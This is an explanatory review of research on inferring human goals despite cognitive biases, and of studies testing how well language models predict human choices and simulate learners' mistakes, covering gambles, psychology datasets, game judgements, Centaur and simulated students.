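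In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer who used the Boltzmann rule to infer the goals of people with systematic biases sometimes ended up with less accurate guesses than it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because he cannot see a larger one further away. The observer assumes he has seen both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

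### Inferring goals from biased people

Chan and colleagues also found that bias can reveal goals if the observer knows what the bias is. They simulated a driver who had to merge into traffic and had one of four levels of concern for speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way at every level, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The observer's log loss in guessing the driver's true goal was 1.38 nats for the far-sighted driver, almost the same as guessing at random among the four levels, and 0.69 for the short-sighted driver.

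In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still got much better results than one that used the Boltzmann rule. But Chan and colleagues told the observer about the bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an observer cannot learn this from behaviour alone.

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's goals and biases together, drawing the biases from a limited set. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full amount. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person prefers the $110. Someone with this bias therefore plans to wait for the larger reward, then takes the smaller one when it becomes available.

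Evans and colleagues simulated a character who walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. A naive character sets out for the cafe and gives in on the way, while a sophisticated one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. They gave their model three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one in which the character took the long way to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could only treat the detour as noise.

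When 50 people saw the same trips, 54% said the character preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so that could easily be an even split. Evans and colleagues accept that agreement with human judges is a limited measure. Their model also makes the normative assumption that the value of a meal before discounting is the true preference. Someone who thought a craving outside the donut shop was as genuine as a plan made at home would interpret the same trips differently.

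In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to model how a person plans, instead of choosing from a fixed list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result meant that this could not work without some assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then separately tried assuming that the person is close to optimal and that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

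Researchers simulated optimal and biased characters on 14-by-14 grids, inferred the rewards, and measured how well a perfect planner would do if it pursued the inferred rewards.

| Method | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over characters |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
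| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method that assumed nothing about rationality recovered only 2.6% of the reward, so it was nearly useless for finding out what the characters wanted, but it predicted their actions well. On new grids it predicted 72.4% of the optimal character's actions, compared with 63.6% for the method with the near-optimal start. A company that wanted to anticipate its customers would therefore choose the method that assumed nothing about rationality.

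Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by their better results, because a neural network plans only approximately. For the optimal character, an exact model recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the planner learned from known goals recovered 86.9%. Better networks could close that gap, but the method would still need the assumptions.

All of these studies used simulated people so that the researchers would know the true goals. More recent work has the same limitation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) estimated attentional biases from actions in real driving scenarios, but the drivers were trained AI agents.

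### Which assumptions are enough

The most straightforward way to separate mistakes from preferences is to know the person's goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and computer scientists deal with the problem, gives the example of a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. If the goal is known and there are some restrictions on what the server might believe, an observer can work out the server's beliefs from his choices. This makes games and exams good places to study error. Knowing the goal is less help with choices about careers or savings, where the goal itself is often uncertain.

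Another possible assumption is that people eventually learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone still finding out which films they like. If the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero over time, an observer can identify the best choice by copying the person's last one, but cannot reliably tell how much better it is than the alternatives. If the person instead settles into the Boltzmann rule, with increasingly accurate estimates of what each option is worth, the observer can also use how often they choose each option to infer how strongly they prefer one to another.

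Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail. They prove that a user with a strong enough confirmation bias, which makes failures of a favoured option look like successes, has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever. An observer who waited for the user's choices to settle would then mistake the error for a preference.

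Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer who sees only the user's choices may be unable to detect a bias. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, but the user perceives half of all failures as successes, so they seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. However long the observer watches, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options do succeed that often. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that when two possible worlds would produce identical records but call for different actions, any method based on the records must fail at least half the time in one of them.

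Intervening can help reveal a bias. Biechy and colleagues' observer makes the user's chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias who already trusts the option keeps choosing it. The test can miss other biases, because someone who overlooks some successes but registers every failure correctly would respond to a run of failures just as an unbiased person would. The method also requires the system to make users' choices fail on purpose, which few users would welcome.

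In principle, an observer could also examine a person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning would show which outcome she wanted only if the observer knew what each part of it meant, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

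It would usually be easier to ask the person. The lottery buyer could say what he thinks the odds are, and an answer of 3 in 1,000 would be good evidence of a mistake, because the adviser can check it against the true odds. Statements about goals are harder to check. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A statement is also behaviour, so treating it as a report of what someone really wants is itself a normative assumption, which is good in many cases but needs limits.

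Language models' training text contains many such statements, along with other people's opinions about who is being foolish. A very capable model might predict extremely well whether the smoker's friends, his doctor, or the smoker himself next January would call his smoking a mistake. If they disagreed, somebody would still have to decide whose judgement to use.

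## Tests of how well AI models predict human choices and mistakes

Researchers can test how well a model predicts people's choices without first determining what those people want. They score the model's forecasts against a record of what people did. In tests of models from 2024, the models predicted more sensible choices than people actually made. In later tests, researchers traced much of this error to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

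### Choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They defined rational choice by expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, which is $5 for both options here. The human choices came from an existing collection in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in which people could see the probabilities and learned the results of their choices.

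The models did this in two ways, either answering immediately or reasoning step by step first. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Predictor | Correlation with what people chose | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
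| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Liu and colleagues' error figures imply that GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value on about 97% of the problems, while most people chose it on only about 74%. GPT-4o therefore did little more than apply the expected-value rule, and its correlation of 0.61 with people's choices mostly reflects how often those choices match the rule.

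The step-by-step forecasts were also too certain. In a trial run, the models gave the same answer every time they received the same problem, whereas people disagree. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a flat prediction that a person will choose it is off by 30 percentage points. The published correlations and errors imply that the shares had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so predicting 50% for every problem would have given a mean squared error of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o. This is partly because the question asked for one person's choice. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models what proportion of people would choose each gamble, and the results were similar.

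The models also did not predict people's choices well when they answered immediately. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers correlated 0.60 with people's choices and only 0.41 with expected value. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to these answers. The best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo sometimes weighted outcomes by their correct probabilities and sometimes treated every outcome as equally likely.

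People depart from expected value in a more specific pattern. They tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain, as lottery buyers do, and to play safe when a gain is likely. With losses, they do the reverse. Some of these choices may reflect attitudes to risk rather than mistakes, but the models mispredicted people either way.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. Its predictions for monkeys were less rational than its predictions for people, and they matched people's actual choices more closely.

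### Why people expect too much of each other

People make the same mistake about each other. In an experiment that Jern and colleagues published in 2017, participants ranked 47 choices that somebody had made between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, X. Choosing X over A and B together, for example, is better evidence of liking X than taking X when nothing else was offered. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that uses a version of the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that people usually choose what they value most.

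Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. Although the model was poor at predicting what people do, it was excellent at predicting how they interpret each other's choices.

People probably have this habit because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an observer has to assume something about how wants lead to choices. The assumption that people pick what they like is simple and works well for predicting which sweets they will choose, but less well for predicting how strangers will gamble. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people correctly predicted whether others would seek or avoid risk, but underestimated how strongly. Frederick's participants similarly overestimated how many others would solve the bat-and-ball problem.

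Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models might overestimate how rational people are. Editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles before models train on them. Human raters may also reward replies that match how they expect people to behave rather than how people actually behave.

People also overestimate how rational others are, so they have trouble noticing when a model makes the same mistake. Someone judging whether a simulated customer seems lifelike will compare it with an imagined customer who is too rational, and may approve a simulation that no real customer resembles. Comparing the simulation with recorded behaviour avoids this problem. However, Liu and colleagues did not have people predict choices in the same 9,831 gambles, so their results do not show whether GPT-4o predicted those choices better or worse than a human forecaster would.

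### What post-training takes away

The gambling study covered one kind of choice and used only assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with the base models they came from. It used Psych-201, a much larger collection of experiments with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

Each record in Psych-201 is a transcript of one person's session. In one experiment, the participant sees a series of compound words and presses E if the word exists in English and R if it does not. In the published example, the participant correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" but mistakenly presses R for "seaplane". A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. Its score is its log loss on the person's actual answer, so it can do well on "seaplane" only by giving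 the error a reasonable probability.

Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-72B scored best, with an average log loss of 1.557 nats. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what the person did. Some of the experiments let people answer with any word they liked, which makes high probabilities harder to achieve.

Binz and colleagues then measured how much worse each model became after post-training. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread:

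d = (average log loss after post-training − average log loss before) / standard deviation of the losses

Averaged over all the experiments, d was 0.11 for training models to follow instructions, 0.14 for training them to reason, and 0.07 for adding vision. The base model was the better predictor in almost every direct comparison.

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. If the losses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.16 means that a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model will be higher than one from the base model about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If the standard deviation were 1 nat, the post-trained model would give about 15% less probability to what people actually did. The effect is modest but consistent, which is possible because d measures only the size of a difference, not how reliably it appears.

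The effect also seems to be growing. Binz and colleagues compared four generations of Qwen models before and after training to follow instructions:

| Generation | Average d |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, but developers also lost more of that ability when they trained the models to be assistants.

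Binz and colleagues also counted how often each model's top answer matched the person's response, and the post-trained models did worse on that measure too. Their worse log loss therefore wasn't only a result of putting more probability on their top answers, which would not change what those answers were. For example, an assistant that gave 95% to "10 cents" on the bat-and-ball problem would have a worse log loss than a base model that gave it 60%, but both would still name the most common answer.

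Post-training worsened predictions of human behavior most in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that rewarding correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, but the experiments measured only the decline in predictive fit, not what happened to the shortcuts inside the models.

### Judging games nobody has played

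Another study compared several generations of models on a task where people are unlikely to have learned the answer beforehand. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, used 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. About 20 people judged each game from its rules before playing it. They estimated the chance of a draw (D) and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw (W), assuming that both players played reasonably. These two numbers give the first player's expected payoff:

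payoff = (1 − D)(2W − 1)

The payoff is 1 if the first player is certain to win, −1 if the second player is, and 0 for an even game.

In one game, the board is a single row of five squares, and a player wins by placing two pieces side by side. The first player can always win by taking the middle square, since the opponent can block only one side. Every version of GPT-5 gave this game a payoff of 1.00, while people gave it 0.61 on average. Many people evidently failed to see the winning move or doubted that the players would find it.

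Collins and colleagues could estimate the payoff under optimal play for 78 of the games. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in those payoffs that each set of judgements accounts for.

| Judge | R² with optimal play |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

The models' fit to human judgements over all 121 games improved from GPT-4 to o1 to o3, then got worse with GPT-5. One would expect this if the models were simply getting better at games, since their judgements would grow closer to people's as they neared human skill and diverge once they were well past it. OpenAI's o3, which matched people best, was only slightly closer to optimal play than people were.

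Collins and colleagues also compared the models with programs that judge a game by playing it out. The judgements of o3 resembled those of the "Intuitive Gamer", a program that looks only a short way ahead, as beginners seem to. GPT-5's judgements were closer to those of a program that searches much more thoroughly.

The models in this study judged each game themselves, because nobody told them to guess what beginners would say. The drop from o3 to GPT-5 therefore shows that the stronger model's own judgement was a worse substitute for a person's, but not that GPT-5 was unable to predict people.

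In a follow-up test, Collins and colleagues replaced "reasonably" with "optimally". o3's judgements became about as close to the optimum as GPT-5's, so o3 had apparently been allowing for imperfect players. GPT-5's judgements hardly got closer to the optimum, which suggests that it had been treating reasonable play as nearly perfect play. But this is a weak test of what a model can do, because the researchers changed only one adverb and didn't tell GPT-5 that the players were beginners or show it examples of the players' judgements.

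### Centaur and its critics

Developers can also train a model to imitate human behaviour. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that they trained further on Psych-101. Llama 3.1 is a language model, and the version they used has 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201, contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for those experiments.

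In 2026, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur again on Psych-201 experiments it had not been trained on. It predicted people's responses better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The gain is fairly clearly positive, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48.

#### Prediction without mechanism

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), psychologists who build theories of the mind, argue that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour with no account of the thinking behind it. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think that Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing that pattern, or almost any other data with a regular pattern. Its success at predicting people is therefore weak evidence of how their minds work.

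Centaur also does not specify how long any mental process takes. That is a gap in a model of error, since people make different mistakes when they are in a hurry. Centaur received written versions of the experiments, while many of the participants had seen pictures or worked against a clock. Nobody had given people the written versions to check whether they would behave the same way.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, make the related objection that a program can match people's answers without working like a person, just as an aeroplane flies without working like a bird. They tested other language models on the two-step task, a well-known learning experiment that had been important to the claims about Centaur. These models had no special training on the task and received only a description of its structure, but they came close to Centaur's fit.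 In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

The objection matters less if the aim is only to predict people, because an accurate forecast is useful even without a theory of the mind. But knowing how people reach their answers becomes valuable when circumstances change, or when a tutor wants to address the cause of a mistake. A model that had only learned that "10 cents" is a popular answer to the bat-and-ball problem would be little help in either case.

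#### What Centaur-style models use

A more damaging possibility is that Centaur continues the participant's pattern of responses without using information about the experiment. Someone who has pressed R six times may well press it again, whatever the question. Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the history of choices, but each pair tested this on only four experiments.

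Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, then removed different parts of the transcripts of 27 experiments. In one experiment, people sort shapes such as "a small white triangle" into two categories and learn after each attempt which category was right. Oh and Gobet kept the layout of the transcripts and the history of choices but replaced the descriptions and feedback with generic wording. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained and left them predicting worse than chance. The models must therefore have been using what the participants saw and learned, at least in most of these experiments.

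In the same study, Centaur's success on familiar experiments depended little on its size. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the choices of new participants in those experiments as well as Centaur did. Training on human data improved log loss by an average of 0.19 nats, while increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved it by only 0.02.

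Model size mattered more on unfamiliar experiments. Eight of the models had scored within 0.03 nats of each other on familiar experiments, but on 18 unfamiliar ones their losses ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the largest model in each family did best. All 14 trained models had beaten an ordinary 14-billion-parameter base model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the unfamiliar ones. This suggests that extra training on human data carries over only partly to situations unlike those in the data. It does not contradict Centaur's gain on new tasks, because most of the 14 models were much smaller than the base model they were compared with.

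Oh and Gobet accept that such models are not theories of the mind. They propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, which is another way to estimate the noise floor. On Psych-101, many different models stopped improving at nearly the same log loss. They may have reached that floor or a limit of their shared training method, and Oh and Gobet say they cannot tell from their results which it was.

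#### The same score by different means

A task in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the critics' general point that similar results can hide different behaviour, and complicates the idea that models are simply more rational than people. Players see four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. They press buttons between 2 and 15 times, then say which one is the odd one out. A single red from button A raises the probability that A is the odd one out from 25% to 37.5%, while a single green instead lowers it to about 6%. The best strategy is always to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the odd one out.

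People got the final answer right about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 67.8% for the best possible player. The best language models did about as well as people overall. Several matched or beat people at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had collected, but every model was worse at deciding which button to press next. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its buttons almost as if it had not been given the earlier results.

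This test measured how the task was played, so it provides no direct evidence about prediction. But a model that assumed people would act as it does would err in an unusual direction on this task, because it would expect people to collect evidence less sensibly than they do.

### A limit of ability or a training target?

Most of the shortfall in today's assistants seems to come from what developers train them to do. The same base model predicts people better before post-training than after it. Centaur is a standard language model further trained on human responses, which made it better at predicting people even in experiments it had not seen. o3's judgements of games moved towards optimal play when its instructions specified it. The ease of these changes suggests that language models are capable of representing human error.

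A model's ability still sets some limits on how well it predicts people. The smaller models in Oh and Gobet's study did worse than the larger ones in unfamiliar experiments, and more data of the same kind would not have helped them much with familiar ones. For the largest model, each doubling of the training data helped less than the last, with the improvement shrinking from 0.016 nats to 0.008. Adding new kinds of experiments would probably help more than adding participants to the old ones.

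It is uncertain how far these results apply to much more capable systems. The newest OpenAI model in the games study is GPT-5, which stronger models have since surpassed. Binz and colleagues needed access to base models, so their study excludes the leading assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among the models tested, more capable base models predicted people better, but the most skilled assistants resembled people less.

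A superintelligent system might be a very poor guide to human behaviour when it relies on its own judgement, but a very good one when it tries to predict what people will do. Its developers could also give it a separate predictor trained on human records, much as the Maia chess models were trained on people's games. But nothing in these results suggests that a system trained only to be right would also become good at predicting human error.

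### From a crowd to a person

A model can predict a group's behavior accurately and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 70% of people fall for a misleading offer, and a model predicts that share exactly. If it did the same for many offers with different success rates, its forecasts would correlate perfectly with the results. But if it knows nothing else about a particular customer, its best guess about whether she will fall for the first offer will be wrong 30% of the time, and its expected log loss cannot fall below about 0.61 nats. The 70% figure is enough for a company to plan a mailing to a million customers, but a tutor with one pupil needs to know whether that pupil is likely to make a given mistake.

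The studies of gambles and games both tested how well models predict groups of people. Liu and colleagues compared forecasts with the share of people who chose each option, and Collins and colleagues mainly compared the models' average judgements with people's. Averages leave out a lot of disagreement. In some of the games, people's opinions split in ways that no model reproduced, even where a model's average was close to theirs.

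Psych-201 lets researchers test predictions about individuals because it records each person's responses along with details such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. Binz and colleagues put these details before the transcript as a short interview, in which the participant might say they were 35. Many researchers use such prompts to make a model answer like a particular person. The details made almost no difference to the predictions, with d between −0.02 and 0.02 depending on the model. This was also true in experiments on development, where behavior is known to vary with age.

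Individuals may still be predictable despite this result. The transcripts already contained everything the person had done earlier in the session, so personal details could help only if they added to that record. If someone has just rejected "seaplane", for example, that may say more about how she will respond to "warzone" than her age or nationality would. The models may also have failed to use details that would have improved a better model's predictions.

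A system has no such record for a new person, so personal details could help it more. For example, knowing someone's university would have helped predict their answers to Frederick's puzzles.

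## Tests of whether capable models can reproduce human errors on demand

Simulating a pupil for a trainee teacher to practise on takes more than predicting what the pupil will probably do. The simulation has to make the pupil's mistake, explain it as the pupil would, and stick to it until somebody gives a good reason to stop. This would be easiest if language models already made human mistakes without being asked.

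### Mistakes that models make unprompted

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 language models from 2023 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs. In one preference question, the respondent receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In a second scenario, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The two choices are the same, since in both the certain option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Yet most people choose the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second.

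On the preference questions, larger and newer models gave more of these human answers. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six as most people do, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On the belief questions, which test errors such as expecting tails after a run of heads, larger and newer models gave fewer human answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

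Bini and colleagues guess that feedback from human raters makes larger models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them find the statistically correct answer, but they tested neither idea. The questions are famous, so the models may have learned some of the answers from textbooks. Still, the better models usually gave the correct answer where there was one, so a user who wants them to make the human mistake has to ask for it.

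Strong models still make mistakes on harder problems. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine errors on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer makes the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

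LeGris and colleagues searched for programs that reproduce such errors. They started with a program that solves the puzzle, had a language model suggest changes to a few lines, and kept a changed version only if it produced the exact wrong grid that a person or model had given. They found a matching program for 49% of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors from two open-weight models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. For both people and models, the faulty programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones, and the most common fault was relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position.

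The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made the error. They measured the chance that a classifier would rank a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, where 0.5 equals guessing. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall, but only 0.57 to 0.63 on the two model settings that were more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than guessing. The classifiers used rough counts of operations and only 56 puzzles, so a finer test might distinguish the errors better.

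However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across puzzles, people's success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of any model setting, while the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. So even if a strong model's mistakes look human, a teacher could not use them to predict where pupils will go wrong.

### Why a model cannot simply forget

A real novice gets a sum wrong because she doesn't know the right method. Prompting a model to act as a novice removes nothing it learned in training. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox and say that a model cannot "unknow" a method. It has to keep making the mistake even though the correct method is still available to it and post-training rewarded it for using that method. Camerer's business students had a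 similar problem when they tried to ignore earnings figures they had seen.

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. For example, the student might add fractions by adding the tops together and the bottoms together. First, she should say that 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6, and make the same mistake with 1/3 + 1/5. Second, her explanations should come from that rule and stay the same when the teacher rewords the question. Third, she should still do the sums that a pupil of her level can do, without random errors or sudden expertise.

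### Simulated students

The vaguest way to ask a model for human error is to describe the person without specifying the mistakes. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this with 750 reading-comprehension questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 had answered. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right.

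Balog and Bakken used half of the pupils as their standard, and those pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, making about one mistake for every 21 that the pupils made. Its simulated pupils' scores also varied less than those of the less capable Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 97.2%. Random guessing came closer to the real spread of scores than any of the models did, even though it got only 37.8% of the questions right.

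Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven models that they were students who had given a particular wrong answer and believed it was correct. Each wrong answer came from a known misconception, which the researchers did not describe to the model. A simulated teacher then either addressed that misconception, addressed a different but plausible one, or said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

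Do and colleagues reasoned that a faithful simulation should switch to the correct answer after the first comment much more often than after the other two. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of simulated students who switch after each comment, in that order, then

selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A score of 1 would mean that students switched only when the comment addressed their misconception, and 0 means that the content of the comment made no difference overall. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems:

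| Model | Right misconception | Different misconception | "Wrong, try again" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models corrected themselves almost regardless of what the teacher said. One problem was to solve |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value is never negative. The simulated student had answered 13. The teacher responded with an irrelevant comment, saying that the bars apply to the whole of x + 1, so the student shouldn't split it up. Qwen3 80B Thinking replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, and gave the correct answer. The teacher hadn't mentioned that fact, so the model must have solved the problem itself and then replied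 as if the lesson had reminded it.

Telling the models to consider whether the comment matched their approach to the problem hardly changed the scores. Models that could solve the problems without help had the lowest scores. This is partly an artifact of the scoring, since a model that always switches cannot respond more to good advice.

Do and colleagues did not give the same comments to real students, so the ideal they measured against is an assumption. A student who made a careless slip might well find it after being told only that the answer was wrong. But the bat-and-ball experiments showed that people don't always correct themselves as readily as these models do.

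#### Novice programmers

Models reproduce human errors better when the instructions name the misconception. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) tested 13 models on 30 common misconceptions about Python, with one multiple-choice question and one true-or-false question for each. Claude Fable 5 drafted the questions and people checked them. The models had to answer as someone with the misconception would.

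One question shows a short program that creates an empty list called lst. The program then checks two conditions joined by "and": that the list has more than zero items, and that its first item equals 1. If both are true, it prints "first element is 1", and otherwise it prints "safe". The question asks for the exact output, with four options:

- "safe"
- an IndexError, the message Python gives when a program asks for an item that isn't there
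- "first element is 1"
- a TypeError, which is a different kind of failure

The correct answer is "safe". Python checks the first condition, finds that the list is empty, and stops without looking for the first item, because "and" needs both sides to be true and one is already false. A student with the misconception that Python always checks both sides will expect the program to look for the first item of an empty list and fail, so she will choose the IndexError. To imitate her, a model has to change that one rule and run the rest of the program correctly. Choosing the TypeError would also be wrong, but it wouldn't follow from her misconception.

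Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that matched the misconception on 96.7% of the 60 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 95%. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter programming model, did so on 45% and gave the correct answer on most of the others. In its written reasoning, it assumed the misconception at first and then switched to solving the problem. The general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size scored 86.7%.

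Yeltekin suggests that training on large amounts of correct code makes it harder for coding models to accept a false rule. The evidence is mixed. Among the older Qwen2.5 models, the coding version did a little worse than the general one at 14 billion parameters, but clearly better at 7 billion.

The true-or-false questions are a weak test, because a model that knows the correct answer can match the misconception just by giving the other one. That doesn't explain the best results, though. Opus 5 missed only two questions in total, so it must have chosen the misconception's answer on at least 28 of the 30 multiple-choice questions. The test didn't measure whether models could keep giving a mistaken answer when challenged, because nobody tried to talk them out of their answers.

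### Methods that help

#### Training on misconceptions

Do and colleagues found that training can make simulated students more selective about which corrections they accept. They had GPT-4o-mini write thousands of replies in which a student accepts a correction if it addresses the misconception, and otherwise defends or repeats the answer, or gets confused. Training on these replies raised Qwen3 4B's selective flip score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on Eedi, a collection of multiple-choice maths questions whose wrong options are labelled with misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.447 and 0.090. Models trained on one set of problems kept much of the improvement when tested on the other. The improved models followed the researchers' idea of a faithful student, which may not match how pupils behave.

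Labelled examples of real misconceptions are scarce because experts have to write them. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) introduces MISTAKE, a method that lets a model generate its own examples. Suppose a question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. The model invents a wrong answer, say 17, and guesses what misconception would produce it, perhaps that the range is the largest number in the list. A simulated student then receives only the question, its answer options and the misconception. If the student also answers 17, the example gets extra weight in training. A vaguer diagnosis, such as that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest, would often fail this check because it could lead to many other answers, such as 12.

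Ross and Andreas tested their models on Eedi questions by giving them a misconception and asking which option a student with it would choose. Training improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only slightly, from 40.8% to 44.4%, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give about 33%. GPT-4.1, without this training, solved 92.4% of the questions but picked the wrong answer that matched the misconception in only 66.3% of cases.

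#### Limiting what the simulated learner knows

Another approach is to take information away from the model instead of asking it to pretend. Yuan and colleagues want developers to state exactly what a simulated learner knows, what causes its errors, and how both change as it learns. They propose a scale from E0, where the developer specifies none of this, to E4, where the developer has fitted the learner's knowledge and progress to data from real students.

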